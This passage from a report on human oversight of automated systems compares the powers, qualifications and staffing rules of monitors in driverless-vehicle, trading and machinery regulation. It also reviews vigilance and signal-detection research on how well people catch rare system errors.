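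The rules on the supervisor don't limit how many vehicles one person may watch. The keeper must provide suitable rooms and computer systems, and the authority must revoke its approval of the operating area if the staffing conditions are no longer met. The rules are stricter for prototype trials, and the supervisor must be present on site.

There is little experience yet to show whether engineers supervise autonomous vehicles better than bus drivers do. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), an overview by the German parliament's research service, reports that cities were running many public transport trials by May 2026, but nobody had introduced such vehicles in significant numbers.

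### Japan does without a driving licence

Japan has had a permit system for driverless services, which its Road Traffic Act calls "specified automated operation", since April 2023. It applies to vehicles at Level 4 on the standard scale of driving automation, which can bring themselves to a safe stop without a driver. According to *レベル４の自動運転移動サービスにおける乗務員乗車型と遠隔監視型について* (加藤, 2023), a government research institute's presentation on how to staff such services, the operator must appoint a supervisor and on-site responders, who carry out some of the supervisor's duties at the vehicle. The supervisor either sits at a site with remote monitoring equipment or rides in the vehicle.

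The supervisor has less to decide than her German counterpart. Under the Act, a remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment is working and end the run immediately if it is not. After a stop, she must find out whether the police have given instructions, and after an accident, she must alert the emergency services and send a responder.

She does not need a driving licence for this, because the licence requirement applies only to people who drive, and the Act excludes specified automated operation from its definition of driving. The transport ministry (MLIT) reasoned in the same way about transport companies' staff in *論点整理について*, a discussion paper from the 2022 fiscal year. It suggested that employees who do everything except drive should not need a licence, but that an employee who takes the controls after an automated run ends becomes a driver and must meet the requirements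 for drivers.

The ministry also suggested dropping the alcohol check that commercial drivers undergo, which is harder to defend than dropping the licence. A supervisor who must notice a failed camera feed and call an ambulance needs to be sober even if she never drives. She needs some of the qualities that make a driver fit for work, such as the self-control that Sterz and colleagues describe, but not the driving skill.

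If a shuttle in Japan breaks down across a junction, someone with a licence may still have to drive it away. The operator can give this task to a responder who can reach the vehicle, so the person at the screen does not need to be able to drive. This arrangement only works if the responder arrives soon enough.

The operator must train its staff, and much of the remaining control comes from limits that the police approve beforehand. The National Police Agency's guide to permit applications, *特定自動運行許可に係る申請書等の記載要領* (2024), lists the details an operator must supply, including the route, the days and hours of operation, the passengers or goods, and the weather in which the vehicle may run. Because the permitted weather is set in advance, the supervisor doesn't have to decide how much fog is too much.

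MLIT's *レベル４自動運行事業者承認チェックリスト案*, a draft checklist for driverless vehicles at airports, is the only document compared here that sets a staffing number for watching several vehicles. If a supervisor watches more than one vehicle and also has to deal with problems on site, the operator must provide at least two people. A supervisor who has walked out to one stranded vehicle is no longer watching the others. If the two jobs are separate, the draft sets no number. The checklist applies only to airports, and the ministry expects to revise the numbers as operations develop.

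### California separates advisers from drivers

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that distinguish two kinds of remote worker by what each can make the vehicle do. Under the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote driver performs part or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. A remote assistant can give the vehicle information or advice in a situation it cannot manage, set it a new goal, or alert it that it needs to fall back to a safe stop. If a delivery van blocked the road, a remote driver could steer around it, while an assistant could tell the vehicle that the van is parked and suggest another street.

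The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department took both definitions from the engineering standard J3016 after companies objected that its draft did not match how the industry divides the work.

Remote drivers must have individual permits from the DMV. They must have held a valid driving licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault accident that injured someone. They must also have had no conviction or licence suspension for driving under the influence in the previous ten years. Their employer must explain to the DMV how it will prevent fatigue. Those who drive heavy trucks must also meet federal knowledge and skill standards for commercial drivers, obey limits on working hours and take part in drug and alcohol testing.

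An assistant needs a valid driving licence but no individual permit. The licence need not be three years old, and the rules for assistants don't cover violation points or fatigue. But the training requirements for assistants and remote drivers are almost word for word the same. Both must learn about the automated driving system, the tools and when to pass a problem to someone else, and their employer must certify them separately for every type of task or request they handle. For ordinary cars, the stricter conditions on remote drivers mostly concern their record and fitness.

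An assistant can also do more than advise. She must be able to immobilise the vehicle and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. Stopping this way may be safe on a quiet street, but it may not be in the fast lane of a motorway. A licence gives at least some assurance that she can tell the difference.

The rules also require a small specialist skill that no ordinary driving test covers. No one choosing a detour for a driverless truck, including an assistant, may rely solely on a commercial map such as Google Maps if it does not show which roads that kind of truck may legally use. The employer could meet this requirement with better maps, training or a dispatcher who chooses the route.

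California does not set a fixed number of vehicles per remote assistant, but a manufacturer must describe how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants to have available. It must also report what triggers a request, how quickly assistants respond, what they can see, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds time limits for the company as a whole. The company must answer calls from police, firefighters and paramedics within 30 seconds, and order its vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a message from local officials. A company with one assistant for 200 cars could meet these limits on most days but miss them badly in an earthquake, when many of the cars would need help at once.

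The test driver watches more continuously than any other monitor in the Californian rules. She sits behind the wheel of a test vehicle, follows both the road and the system, and must be able to take control immediately. The operator in the fatal Uber crash of 2018 had this role. A test driver needs an individual permit and a driving record as good as a remote driver's. According to the California DMV, she must also know the limits of the technology and be able to drive safely in all conditions she might meet. Her training includes recovering from dangerous situations, and the manufacturer must match her experience to the maturity of the system. She needs both driving skill and technical knowledge because she has no time to call an expert.

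### Trading firms must have two people watching

A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first one, so Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires two parties to monitor a firm's algorithmic trading in real time for as long as the firm is sending orders. The first is the trader in charge of the algorithm, and the second is the firm's risk management function or an independent risk control function set up for the purpose. The second monitor must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them.

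An algorithm meant to sell a million shares over a day might start selling them all in the first minute. The trader knows the strategy, so he is more likely than the risk monitor to see that this is wrong. But if the price has moved in his favour, he also has a reason to let the algorithm keep running. The risk monitor may know the strategy less well but has no such reason. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the trader brings knowledge, and the monitor's independence makes fitting intentions more likely.

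Article 16 requires the monitoring system to generate an alert within five seconds of the event. That limit applies only to the software; staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for taking remedial action as soon as possible. Because an algorithm can act much faster than a person can respond, the firm also needs automatic controls. Under Article 15, a trading system that has executed a strategy a set number of times must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

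The main emergency power is the kill function in Article 12, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets to which it is connected. The firm must have this function. It could stop the sort of runaway trading that cost Knight Capital more than $400 million in 2012, but it does not undo executed trades. If the algorithm has sold 600,000 shares before someone activates the kill function, the firm still has to decide whether to buy them back and at what price. That decision requires a trader, although almost anyone can learn to cancel the remaining orders.

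The Regulation does not prescribe a degree or a licence. It divides the knowledge among several groups of staff instead:

- Between them, the people who manage the algorithms must have enough technical knowledge of the systems, of how to monitor and test them, of the trading strategies and of the firm's legal obligations.
- Risk and compliance staff must know enough about algorithmic trading and strategies, be able to follow up automatic alerts and have the authority to challenge the traders.
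- Compliance staff must also have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms work. They must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge.

Compliance staff must also have access to the kill function or be able at any time to reach someone who does. A compliance lawyer may therefore be able to cancel all of the firm's outstanding orders without being able to explain in detail how any of its algorithms sets a price. Her general understanding is legally sufficient because she can telephone the experts. A data analyst could monitor benefit payments under a similar arrangement, with a caseworker on call. The trading rules are more explicit about this contact than the AI Act, which requires "necessary support". Trading firms must periodically test their communication channels, including for emergencies outside trading hours.

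There is no limit on how many algorithms one person may monitor, but the firm must employ a "sufficient number" of skilled staff. The firm decides what number is sufficient, though a supervisor may disagree.

### The machine has to inform its supervisor

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the EU's new law on machinery, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers driverless machines, such as a tractor that sprays an orchard. Annex III describes a "supervisory function" through which a remote supervisor receives information and alerts from the machine and gives it a limited set of orders. The Regulation calls this surveillance "non-permanent", so the supervisor need not watch continuously.

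She may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must not let her do anything else, because steering remotely could create a new danger. It must allow even these actions only when she can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are operating. For example, she should not be able to restart the tractor from her office if a branch covers its camera.

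The manufacturer must also design what the supervisor sees so that it gives her a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position. It must alert her to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or imminent, that require her to intervene. The machine must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active. This protects against a broken connection, but not against a supervisor who has fallen asleep while the screen is working.

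A good interface could greatly reduce the expertise a supervisor needs. A supervisor who gets the message "person within three metres of the sprayer" can press stop without knowing anything about orchards. But the requirement to signal unforeseen situations is difficult to meet in full. A manufacturer can program alerts for hazards its engineers foresaw, such as a person or a steep slope. If the tractor sprays the wrong chemical because someone mislabelled the tank, every sensor may report normal operation, while a farmer who recognised the smell could detect the mistake.

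The Regulation does not set qualifications for the supervisor or limit how many machines one supervisor may watch. It is a product law addressed mainly to manufacturers, and separate EU rules for employers cover the training of workers who use machines. The omission therefore does not show that legislators thought anybody could do the job. The provisions may change once the Commission adds the AI requirements that the Digital Omnibus calls for.

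### Do narrower powers go with lower demands?

| Monitor | Task | Permitted interventions | Required qualifications | Limit on systems per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: technical supervisor | respond to signals from the vehicle and investigate stops | release manoeuvres, deactivate, drive manually after a defect | engineering degree or technician's qualification, manufacturer training, licence, reliability | none in the rules on supervisors |
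| Germany: supervisor's helper | carry out the supervisor's duties for her | release manoeuvres or drive, if licensed | three years' experience, yearly training and practical test | none in the rules on supervisors |
| Japan: supervisor of specified automated operation | check the monitoring equipment and respond to stops and accidents | end the run, call for help, send a responder | training by the operator, no driving licence | none on roads; a draft for airports requires two people in some cases |
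| California: remote driver | drive from a distance | steer, brake, accelerate, stop | permit, three years' licence with a good record, training for each task | no fixed number |
| California: remote assistant | answer the vehicle's requests | advise, set new goals, stop | valid licence, training for each type of request | no fixed number |
| EU trading: trader and risk monitor | watch all algorithmic trading in real time | remedial action, up to withdrawing from the market | sufficient knowledge of systems and strategies, no set diploma | "sufficient number" of staff |
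| EU trading: compliance staff | check that the firm follows the rules | challenge traders; use the kill function or reach someone who can | general understanding of the algorithms, contact with experts | "sufficient number" of staff |
| EU machinery: supervisor | receive information and alerts | stop, start, move to a safe position | none in the Machinery Regulation | none |

The table seems at first to support the idea that a monitor with narrower powers needs less domain competence. The Japanese supervisor cannot steer and needs no licence. California sets lower requirements for the assistant who advises than for the person who drives. The machinery supervisor has the shortest list of permitted actions and no prescribed qualification.

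Each of these cases is weaker than it looks. The machinery rules are weak evidence because they barely cover workers. In California, the two jobs clearly differ in the domain competence they require for heavy trucks, because only remote drivers must meet the federal standards for commercial drivers. For cars the difference is small, since both jobs require a licence and the extra conditions concern the driver's past conduct. Japan is the strongest case, although its operators still need someone with a licence to drive a stranded vehicle away.

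Germany's supervisor normally cannot steer, yet she needs more formal education than California's remote driver, who can. This refutes the broader claim that a monitor with few powers needs few qualifications, but not the claim about domain competence, if the domain is driving. Her engineering education helps her understand the vehicle and find out why it stopped, which is system competence. For driving itself, Germany requires a licence and an acceptable record, roughly what California requires of its remote workers.

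The trading rules let compliance staff have the kill function with only a general understanding of the algorithms. The function leaves them very little choice but has an enormous effect. It therefore fits the pattern that narrower powers require less expertise only if "narrow" means leaving few decisions to the user, rather than being able to do little damage. That meaning also makes better sense of the other rules. Stopping a shuttle requires one decision, whereas steering it past a van requires a series of them, each depending on the one before.

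Restarting a system usually takes more knowledge than stopping it. Germany's supervisor must investigate before a stopped vehicle moves again, and a trading firm must designate the person who turns a disabled system back on. The Regulation prescribes no qualification for the machinery supervisor who restarts a machine, but she can do so only when she can see the area and the protective devices work. These conditions are built into the machine and partly replace the investigation that an engineer carries out in Germany.

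The benefits office could divide the work the same way, letting the data analyst pause payments as soon as the totals look wrong but requiring her to call both a technician and a caseworker before payments resume. The technician would find out why approvals had jumped, and the caseworker would judge whether the new awards were right. Deciding to pause would still be harder for her than for most of the monitors in the table, because she needs to know enough about benefits to see which payments cannot be held overnight.

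## How well do people watch a system that rarely fails?

A qualified monitor with a working stop button still has to notice that something is wrong. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of research on sustained attention, the psychologist Norman Mackworth accepted a commission in 1943 to find out why British air crews were missing German submarines on their radar. He later had volunteers watch a dial like a clock face for two hours. Its hand moved in regular steps but occasionally made a double step, and the volunteers had to report every one.

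Mackworth's volunteers reported fewer signals after the first half hour. This decline is the vigilance decrement that worried Bainbridge. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of some 75 years of research, notes that Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging the volunteers to be especially attentive had no effect, so telling a monitor to concentrate harder will probably not achieve much either.

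The decline in vigilance typically sets in within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, a paper on measuring the decline from brain activity. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review, cites a monotonous task on which detection fell by 15 per cent in 30 minutes. The size of the drop varies a good deal with the task. Jumping spiders show a similar decline, which caffeine reduces, so a poor attitude to work can't be the only cause.

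### Sensitivity and criterion

A monitor who flags fewer errors than before may have become worse at recognising them, or may recognise them just as well but want more evidence before flagging them. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how people detect wrong or unfair outputs from AI systems.

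Every claim on the benefits monitor's screen shows her some evidence of an error, such as an unusually large award. Wrong claims usually show more evidence than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, because some correct awards look strange and some wrong ones look ordinary. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average amount of evidence in the two groups, divided by the standard deviation within each group. Her criterion is the amount of evidence at which she flags a claim, and a wrong claim she doesn't flag is a miss.

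If the evidence in both groups follows a normal distribution with the same spread, anyone can calculate sensitivity from two observed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. It is zero for 50 per cent, positive above that and negative below.

Suppose the system makes 10 harmful errors in a day's 10,000 claims. Using a dashboard that highlights unusual claims, the monitor flags 80 per cent of the errors and 2 per cent of the correct claims. She catches 8 errors but also flags about 200 correct claims, so under 4 per cent of the roughly 208 claims she flags contain errors. If a caseworker needs a quarter of an hour to check each one, checking the day's flagged claims takes 52 hours.

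With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and the same hit rate, she would flag only 18 claims, of which 8 would be real. But she can't achieve both rates only by being stricter. Her sensitivity in the first case is 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9, and the second case requires about 3.9. If her sensitivity stays at 2.9 and she raises her criterion until the false alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, her hit rate falls to about 42 per cent.

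| | Errors caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Time to check the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate of 2% | 8 | 200 | under 4% | 52 hours |
| 0.1%, through higher sensitivity | 8 | 10 | 44% | 4½ hours |
| 0.1%, through a stricter criterion | 4 | 10 | just under 30% | 3½ hours |

A better display or more knowledge of benefits law might move the office from the first row to the second, but a memo against needless flags can only move it to the third. The best criterion depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

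The same arithmetic applies when hospital laboratories use AI to look for rare mistakes, such as a tube that contains another patient's blood. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, warns that a slightly higher false alarm rate can create a lot of manual checking, while missed errors barely affect overall accuracy. A benefits monitor who never flagged anything, for example, would still judge 99.9 per cent of claims correctly. The review therefore recommends reporting the number of alerts per specimen tested and the work they create.

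Counting a monitor's hits and misses requires a standard for what an error is. The rules determine whether a sum is wrong, but Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose the standard for unfairness. If the system queries recent arrivals' documents twice as often as other people's, a monitor who lets this pass has missed a deviation under some definitions of fairness and correctly ignored a normal pattern under others.

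### Why detection declines

Psychologists have used signal detection theory to study what changes during a long watch, and they have disagreed about the answer since 1963. That year Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers became stricter about what they reported as a signal but did not lose sensitivity, even though the hit rate in their experiment had not fallen. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think the pace of the work may explain the difference. Mackworth and Taylor's watchers responded every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less often.

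In the late 1970s the psychologist Parasuraman proposed a more exact rule, that sensitivity falls only when events come at intervals of about 2.5 seconds or less and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard. A monitor whose dashboard shows only today's approval rate has to make that sort of comparison, using a remembered normal rate. Showing last week's rate beside today's would remove the need to remember.

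A larger analysis by See and colleagues (1995) weakened the rule. It combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority, including slow tasks and tasks that required no memory. The average loss was 0.71, measured in units of the unexplained variation within each experiment, so it cannot be converted into a percentage of missed signals. An earlier review by Swets estimated that, where the loss was significant, it was roughly 20 per cent of d′, a measure of sensitivity.

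Thomson and colleagues objected that much of this loss could be an illusion. A watcher might catch 80 per cent of targets and raise 2 false alarms in 200 normal cases. If she then became stricter about when to raise an alarm, without losing any sensitivity, her hit rate might drop to 60 per cent and her expected false alarms to fewer than one. Because false alarms were already close to zero, the experimenter would see a large fall in hits but almost no change in false alarms, and may well calculate a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but think it "certainly unwarranted" to dismiss every reported loss.

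Watchers may also stop paying attention for a while. When researchers allowed for such lapses in data from one large study, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared. In the benefits office, an alarm could regain the attention of a monitor whose mind has wandered, but it would do little for one who has seen that approvals are at 88 per cent and decided this isn't strange enough to report.

The many theories about why people become stricter or drift off include exhausted mental resources, habituation to a repeated stimulus, mind-wandering and deliberate resting. Klein and Feltmate think each contains some truth but none will explain every case. Another theory, particularly relevant to monitors, is that people begin a watch by overestimating how often targets will appear, then report fewer as they learn the real rate. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this theory. If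 it is right, part of the decline comes from people correctly learning that the system rarely fails.

Rare targets are also harder to catch from the start. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays that contained a target between 2 and 36 per cent. When targets were rarer, people had fewer hits and fewer false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people who label data for AI systems. In one condition where 10 per cent of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them.

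Combining several people's judgements usually reduced both misses and false alarms in those experiments, but it did not reduce misses in that condition. When each person is more likely to miss a target than to see it, a majority vote misses even more. If three people each miss 60 per cent of errors independently, the majority misses about 65 per cent. The benefits office would do better to act whenever any one of the three raised a flag. That would catch 78 per cent of errors, but the office would also have to deal with nearly all the false alarms from all three people.

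### Watching automation instead of a dial

Mackworth's volunteers looked for the signals themselves, whereas a monitor watches a machine that is supposed to deal with those signals. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reproduced this situation with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. They had to catch any it missed.

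For some participants, an automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing when it missed a malfunction, which the researchers attributed to complacency. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they noticed these failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

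In this experiment, people who had other work to do were worse at detecting failures when the automated routine's performance never changed, even if it was constantly poor. People often cite the experiment as proof that reliable automation makes people careless, but that claim is broader than the result. The participants may not have been careless, since steering and fuel needed their hands and the routine did not. The benefits monitor who spends her mornings deciding difficult claims is in a similar position, and she may neglect the dashboard for the same reason.

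Three years later, Molloy and Parasuraman made failure much rarer in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. More people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both in a simple monitoring task and in a complex one performed alongside other tasks. People who did the complex monitoring task with no other tasks noticed equally well in both periods. Monitors may therefore do best when monitoring is demanding enough to hold their attention and is their only task.

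A monitor who notices a failure may still be slow to deal with it if she has lost touch with what the system has been doing. Human-factors researchers call such a person "out of the loop", in a different sense from the legal one. They also say she has poor situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. When an expert system for a navigation task failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much control they had kept over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes mixed evidence on whether more automation always makes the problem worse.

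When the benefits monitor sees at three in the afternoon that approvals have reached 95 per cent, she has to work out when the rise began, which claims it affects and whether a rule changed that morning. If she has followed the system all day, she may already know. Otherwise she has until the midnight payment run to reconstruct what happened.

### Experiments with AI systems

The systems in those experiments failed visibly on a gauge, but AI systems can produce wrong work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants easily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran generic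 checks that could not reveal the problem or misread evidence that did.

That confidence should worry an organisation that asks its monitors how attentive they are, because people who were missing defects would have given reassuring answers. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some had noticed they were being careless only when something went visibly wrong. One recalled an AI system citing an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". The interviews did not show whether this renewed care lasts beyond the immediate failure.

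There is also much evidence that people interfere too much. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* sets out a 2025 argument by the psychologists Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey. When an AI system is more accurate than a person, the two together often do better than the person alone but worse than the system alone. Studies have found this in medical diagnosis, baggage screening, matching faces and spotting fake reviews. The article suggests that people underestimate the system, trust human judgement more than a machine's, and want to feel they have contributed.

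In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber asked 36 people to detect financial fraud, first unaided and then with a system that pointed them to important information. The researchers told one group that the system was 100 per cent reliable, another 90 and a third 80, and gave the fourth no figure. Only the people who believed it was always right followed it systematically. Each group had only about nine people, so the result is suggestive at best.

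People who are bad at telling when a system is wrong can both trust it too much and override it too often. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment with an aid that recommended steering left or right, people followed 75.3 per cent of its correct recommendations and 56.6 per cent of its wrong ones. They had some idea when it was wrong, though the difference between the two rates was not significant in an earlier experiment by the same researchers.

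Suppose people behaved like this with an aid that was right 90 times out of 100. They would rightly reject about 4 of its 10 wrong recommendations and wrongly reject about 22 of its 90 correct ones, so the number of correct decisions would fall from 90 to about 72. When there are only two options and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

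The benefits monitor is far from that. Under 4 per cent of the claims she flags contain real errors, so if she reversed every claim she flagged, she would correct 8 errors and create about 200 new ones. Her flags are useful only because a caseworker can check them before anyone changes the result. In one respect she is safer than the people in most of these experiments, who had to make every decision. If she leaves a claim alone, the system's decision stands, and it is usually correct.

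### What short experiments leave out

Most laboratory participants, many of them students, spend an hour or two on an unfamiliar task and have little to lose, but inexperience does not explain all of the results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 per cent when the suggestion was correct to 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which was enough to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, far more than anyone would tolerate in a working product.

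The frequency of failures is a bigger obstacle to applying laboratory results. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three classic curves of declining detection, all from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. A benefits system that goes wrong on 5 of 250 working days gives its monitor one bad day every ten weeks. Her hit rate might be much worse than a laboratory volunteer's because she has stopped expecting failures, or better because she has learned what a normal day looks like. A half-hour session can't show which is true, or whether her skills fade over a year.

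Offices also have many interruptions, which laboratories try to exclude. In Mackworth's experiments, detection recovered when a telephone rang, so a monitor whose colleagues keep asking her questions may see her detection decline less than a volunteer alone in a quiet room would. If answering those questions becomes a second job, her situation is closer to that of the people in Parasuraman's experiments, who steered a simulated aircraft while monitoring.

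The stakes affect the criterion, which is how readily a person raises a flag. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, non-experts did a simulated medical task, and it made no difference whether the AI tended to miss disease or to report it falsely. The researchers suggested that participants may have given the two mistakes equal weight, which physicians usually don't. A volunteer's criterion is therefore a poor guide to that of someone who knows that a miss could leave a family unable to pay its rent.

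Researchers have made the tasks less realistic partly because they need a fair number of false alarms to estimate sensitivity, and people on a real watch make very few. Jerison, one of the early vigilance researchers, objected in the 1970s that encouraging false alarms might remove what made the task a test of sustained attention. Swets reviewed about 30 studies from that decade, around half of them in industrial workplaces, and found that watchers consistently needed more evidence to report a signal as time went on, while a loss of sensitivity was not very likely.

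### Are better systems harder to supervise?

Critics of human oversight often claim that people get worse at supervising a system as it improves. This is plausible if supervision is measured by the share of errors people catch. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, they learn to expect none, and a steady record gives them little reason to look. The evidence is indirect, because most of it comes from varying how often targets appear, and Parasuraman and colleagues' result was more about constant reliability than high reliability.

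If all errors are equally harmful, the harm that gets past the monitor can be measured as the number of errors multiplied by the share she misses. Suppose an early version of the benefits system makes 100 errors a day and the monitor catches 80 per cent, so 20 get through. A later version makes 10 a day, and she becomes less watchful and catches 40 per cent. Her hit rate has halved, but only 6 errors get through, and even if she caught none, only 10 would.

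The claim can still hold for total harm when the improvement is modest. If errors fall from 100 to 70 and the monitor's hit rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent, 28 errors get through instead of 20. With an initial hit rate of 80 per cent, the office is certain to be better off only if the system makes fewer than a fifth as many errors as before, because fewer errors would then get through even if she caught none.

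Some errors do more harm than others, though. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which accurate predictions of whether a patient was heading for an emergency improved people's performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the predictions were most wrong, performance got worse by more than 100 per cent, even though people could also see data that did not support the predictions. A success rate can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so these figures must use some other scale, and we can't tell from them how many patients would be harmed. Morey, the study's first author, and Rayo warn in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* that an average gain can hide rare but severe failures.

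Errors can also arrive together. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* begins with a hypothetical heart-screening system that works for months until a malfunction makes it miss heart murmurs. In the benefits office, the version with 10 scattered errors a day makes 2,500 in a year of 250 working days. If its replacement makes only one a day, but once a year a corrupted data feed causes 3,000 wrong awards in a single afternoon, the replacement makes 3,250 errors a year, more than the old version. Only about 250 of those matter if the monitor stops the payments that night.

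On an ordinary day, she can add very little to the new system by looking for individual mistakes. At her old hit and false alarm rates, only about one in 250 of her flags would be a real mistake. Most of her value would depend on noticing a sudden change in the totals one afternoon a year, so the office should give her fewer claims to search through and make such a change very hard to overlook.

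## What can a monitor without domain expertise detect?

Anyone can notice a sudden jump in approvals, but almost nobody without training in benefits law would notice that one lone parent's award is a tenth too low. A layperson can detect many deviations between these extremes if someone who knows the field first provides something to check against, such as a written rule or a figure for comparison.

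### Available, noticed and understood

According to Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework, a monitor can detect a deviation only if the relevant information is available to her, she notices it, and she interprets it correctly.

She could miss the fault that makes the benefits system treat a blank income field as zero in all three ways. The dashboard may show only total approvals. If the broken web form affects 100 of the day's 10,000 claims, the approval rate can rise by at most one percentage point, and a professor of social law would learn no more from that screen than the data analyst does. Both would learn a lot from the share of claims with no declared income, but only if the provider and the authority had decided to display it, and if it did not arrive a week late or appear only in another department's software. Domain competence helps people choose what to display, but they make that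 choice before the monitor starts work.

Suppose the dashboard does show this share, and it has doubled from 1 to 2 per cent. Whether the monitor notices depends on the layout, the alerts and her attention, and knowing benefits law does little to keep her attentive. Experts have an advantage when no display guides them, because they know where faults are easily missed. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) found that wrong advice was particularly harmful on two chest X-rays that required readers to check behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where abnormalities are often missed.

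Even experts look less carefully where a system has found nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the median radiologist found 71 per cent of cancers, but only 39 per cent of those the AI had missed. The radiologists also looked at those cases less often and for less time.

Domain competence matters most for interpretation. The analyst sees that twice as many claimants as usual have declared no income, and suspects a fault in the web form. A caseworker may know that the local canneries lay off seasonal staff in the same week every year, so the rise could be genuine. Gaube and colleagues suggest that clear standards, good records and feedback on past outcomes can help people interpret what they see. With last year's figures, for example, the analyst could have found the seasonal pattern herself. She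 would still need to know the rules to decide whether a cannery worker's redundancy pay counts as income.

### Which deviations need which knowledge?

Gaube and colleagues give examples of useful cues, including unusual distributions of outputs, broken rules and conflicts with outside benchmarks, but they do not say who could recognise each one. The table below sorts deviations by the knowledge needed to recognise them. Here, a layperson is someone who has no domain expertise but has learned how this particular system works.

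| Deviation | In the benefits office | Who can notice it | Who can tell whether it is a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage or breached limit | no payments go out, or one exceeds the cap | trained layperson | trained layperson |
| Sudden change in volume or refusal rate | refusals fall from 20 to 5 per cent | trained layperson | technician or caseworker |
| Broken explicit rule | a full-time student receives a payment that students cannot have | layperson with a prepared check | the same person, unless the rule has exceptions |
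| Conflict with an outside benchmark | the system's award differs from a caseworker's independent decision | layperson with a prepared benchmark | someone who knows how reliable the benchmark is |
| Unequal treatment visible only in aggregate | the system refuses 30 per cent of recent arrivals and 20 per cent of others | layperson with figures for each group | caseworker or lawyer |
| Plausible but wrong individual output | a lone parent's award is a tenth too low | caseworker with the file | caseworker with the file |

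A monitor needs the least knowledge to detect an outage or a breached limit, because someone else has already decided what counts as wrong. If a payment exceeds the cap, she only needs to know the cap and whom to call. She needs to understand the system better to notice that a data feed has failed silently, because the dashboard may look the same as on a quiet day.

To recognise an unusual refusal rate, a monitor needs to know how much the rate normally varies. With 10,000 claims a day and an underlying refusal rate of 20 per cent, chance alone would typically move the daily rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a day at 18 per cent would be five standard deviations below the average. Real rates vary more, because different people claim at the end of the month than at the beginning. An analyst who has plotted these figures for a year probably knows their usual range better than a caseworker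 who has spent it reading files. But both could miss a slow change. If the refusal rate fell by 0.05 percentage points a day, it would halve in 200 working days without any day looking different from the one before.

The analyst missed the student's wrong payment because nobody had told her that full-time students could not receive it. Once a caseworker writes that rule down, a program can compare every award with the claimant's student status and give the analyst a list of awards that break the rule. If the law makes an exception for students with disabilities, the list will contain false alarms until the caseworker adds the exception. Some circumstances do not fit a checklist. The EDPS gives undocumented hardship as an example, and recommends that a welfare system alert a person to such claims.

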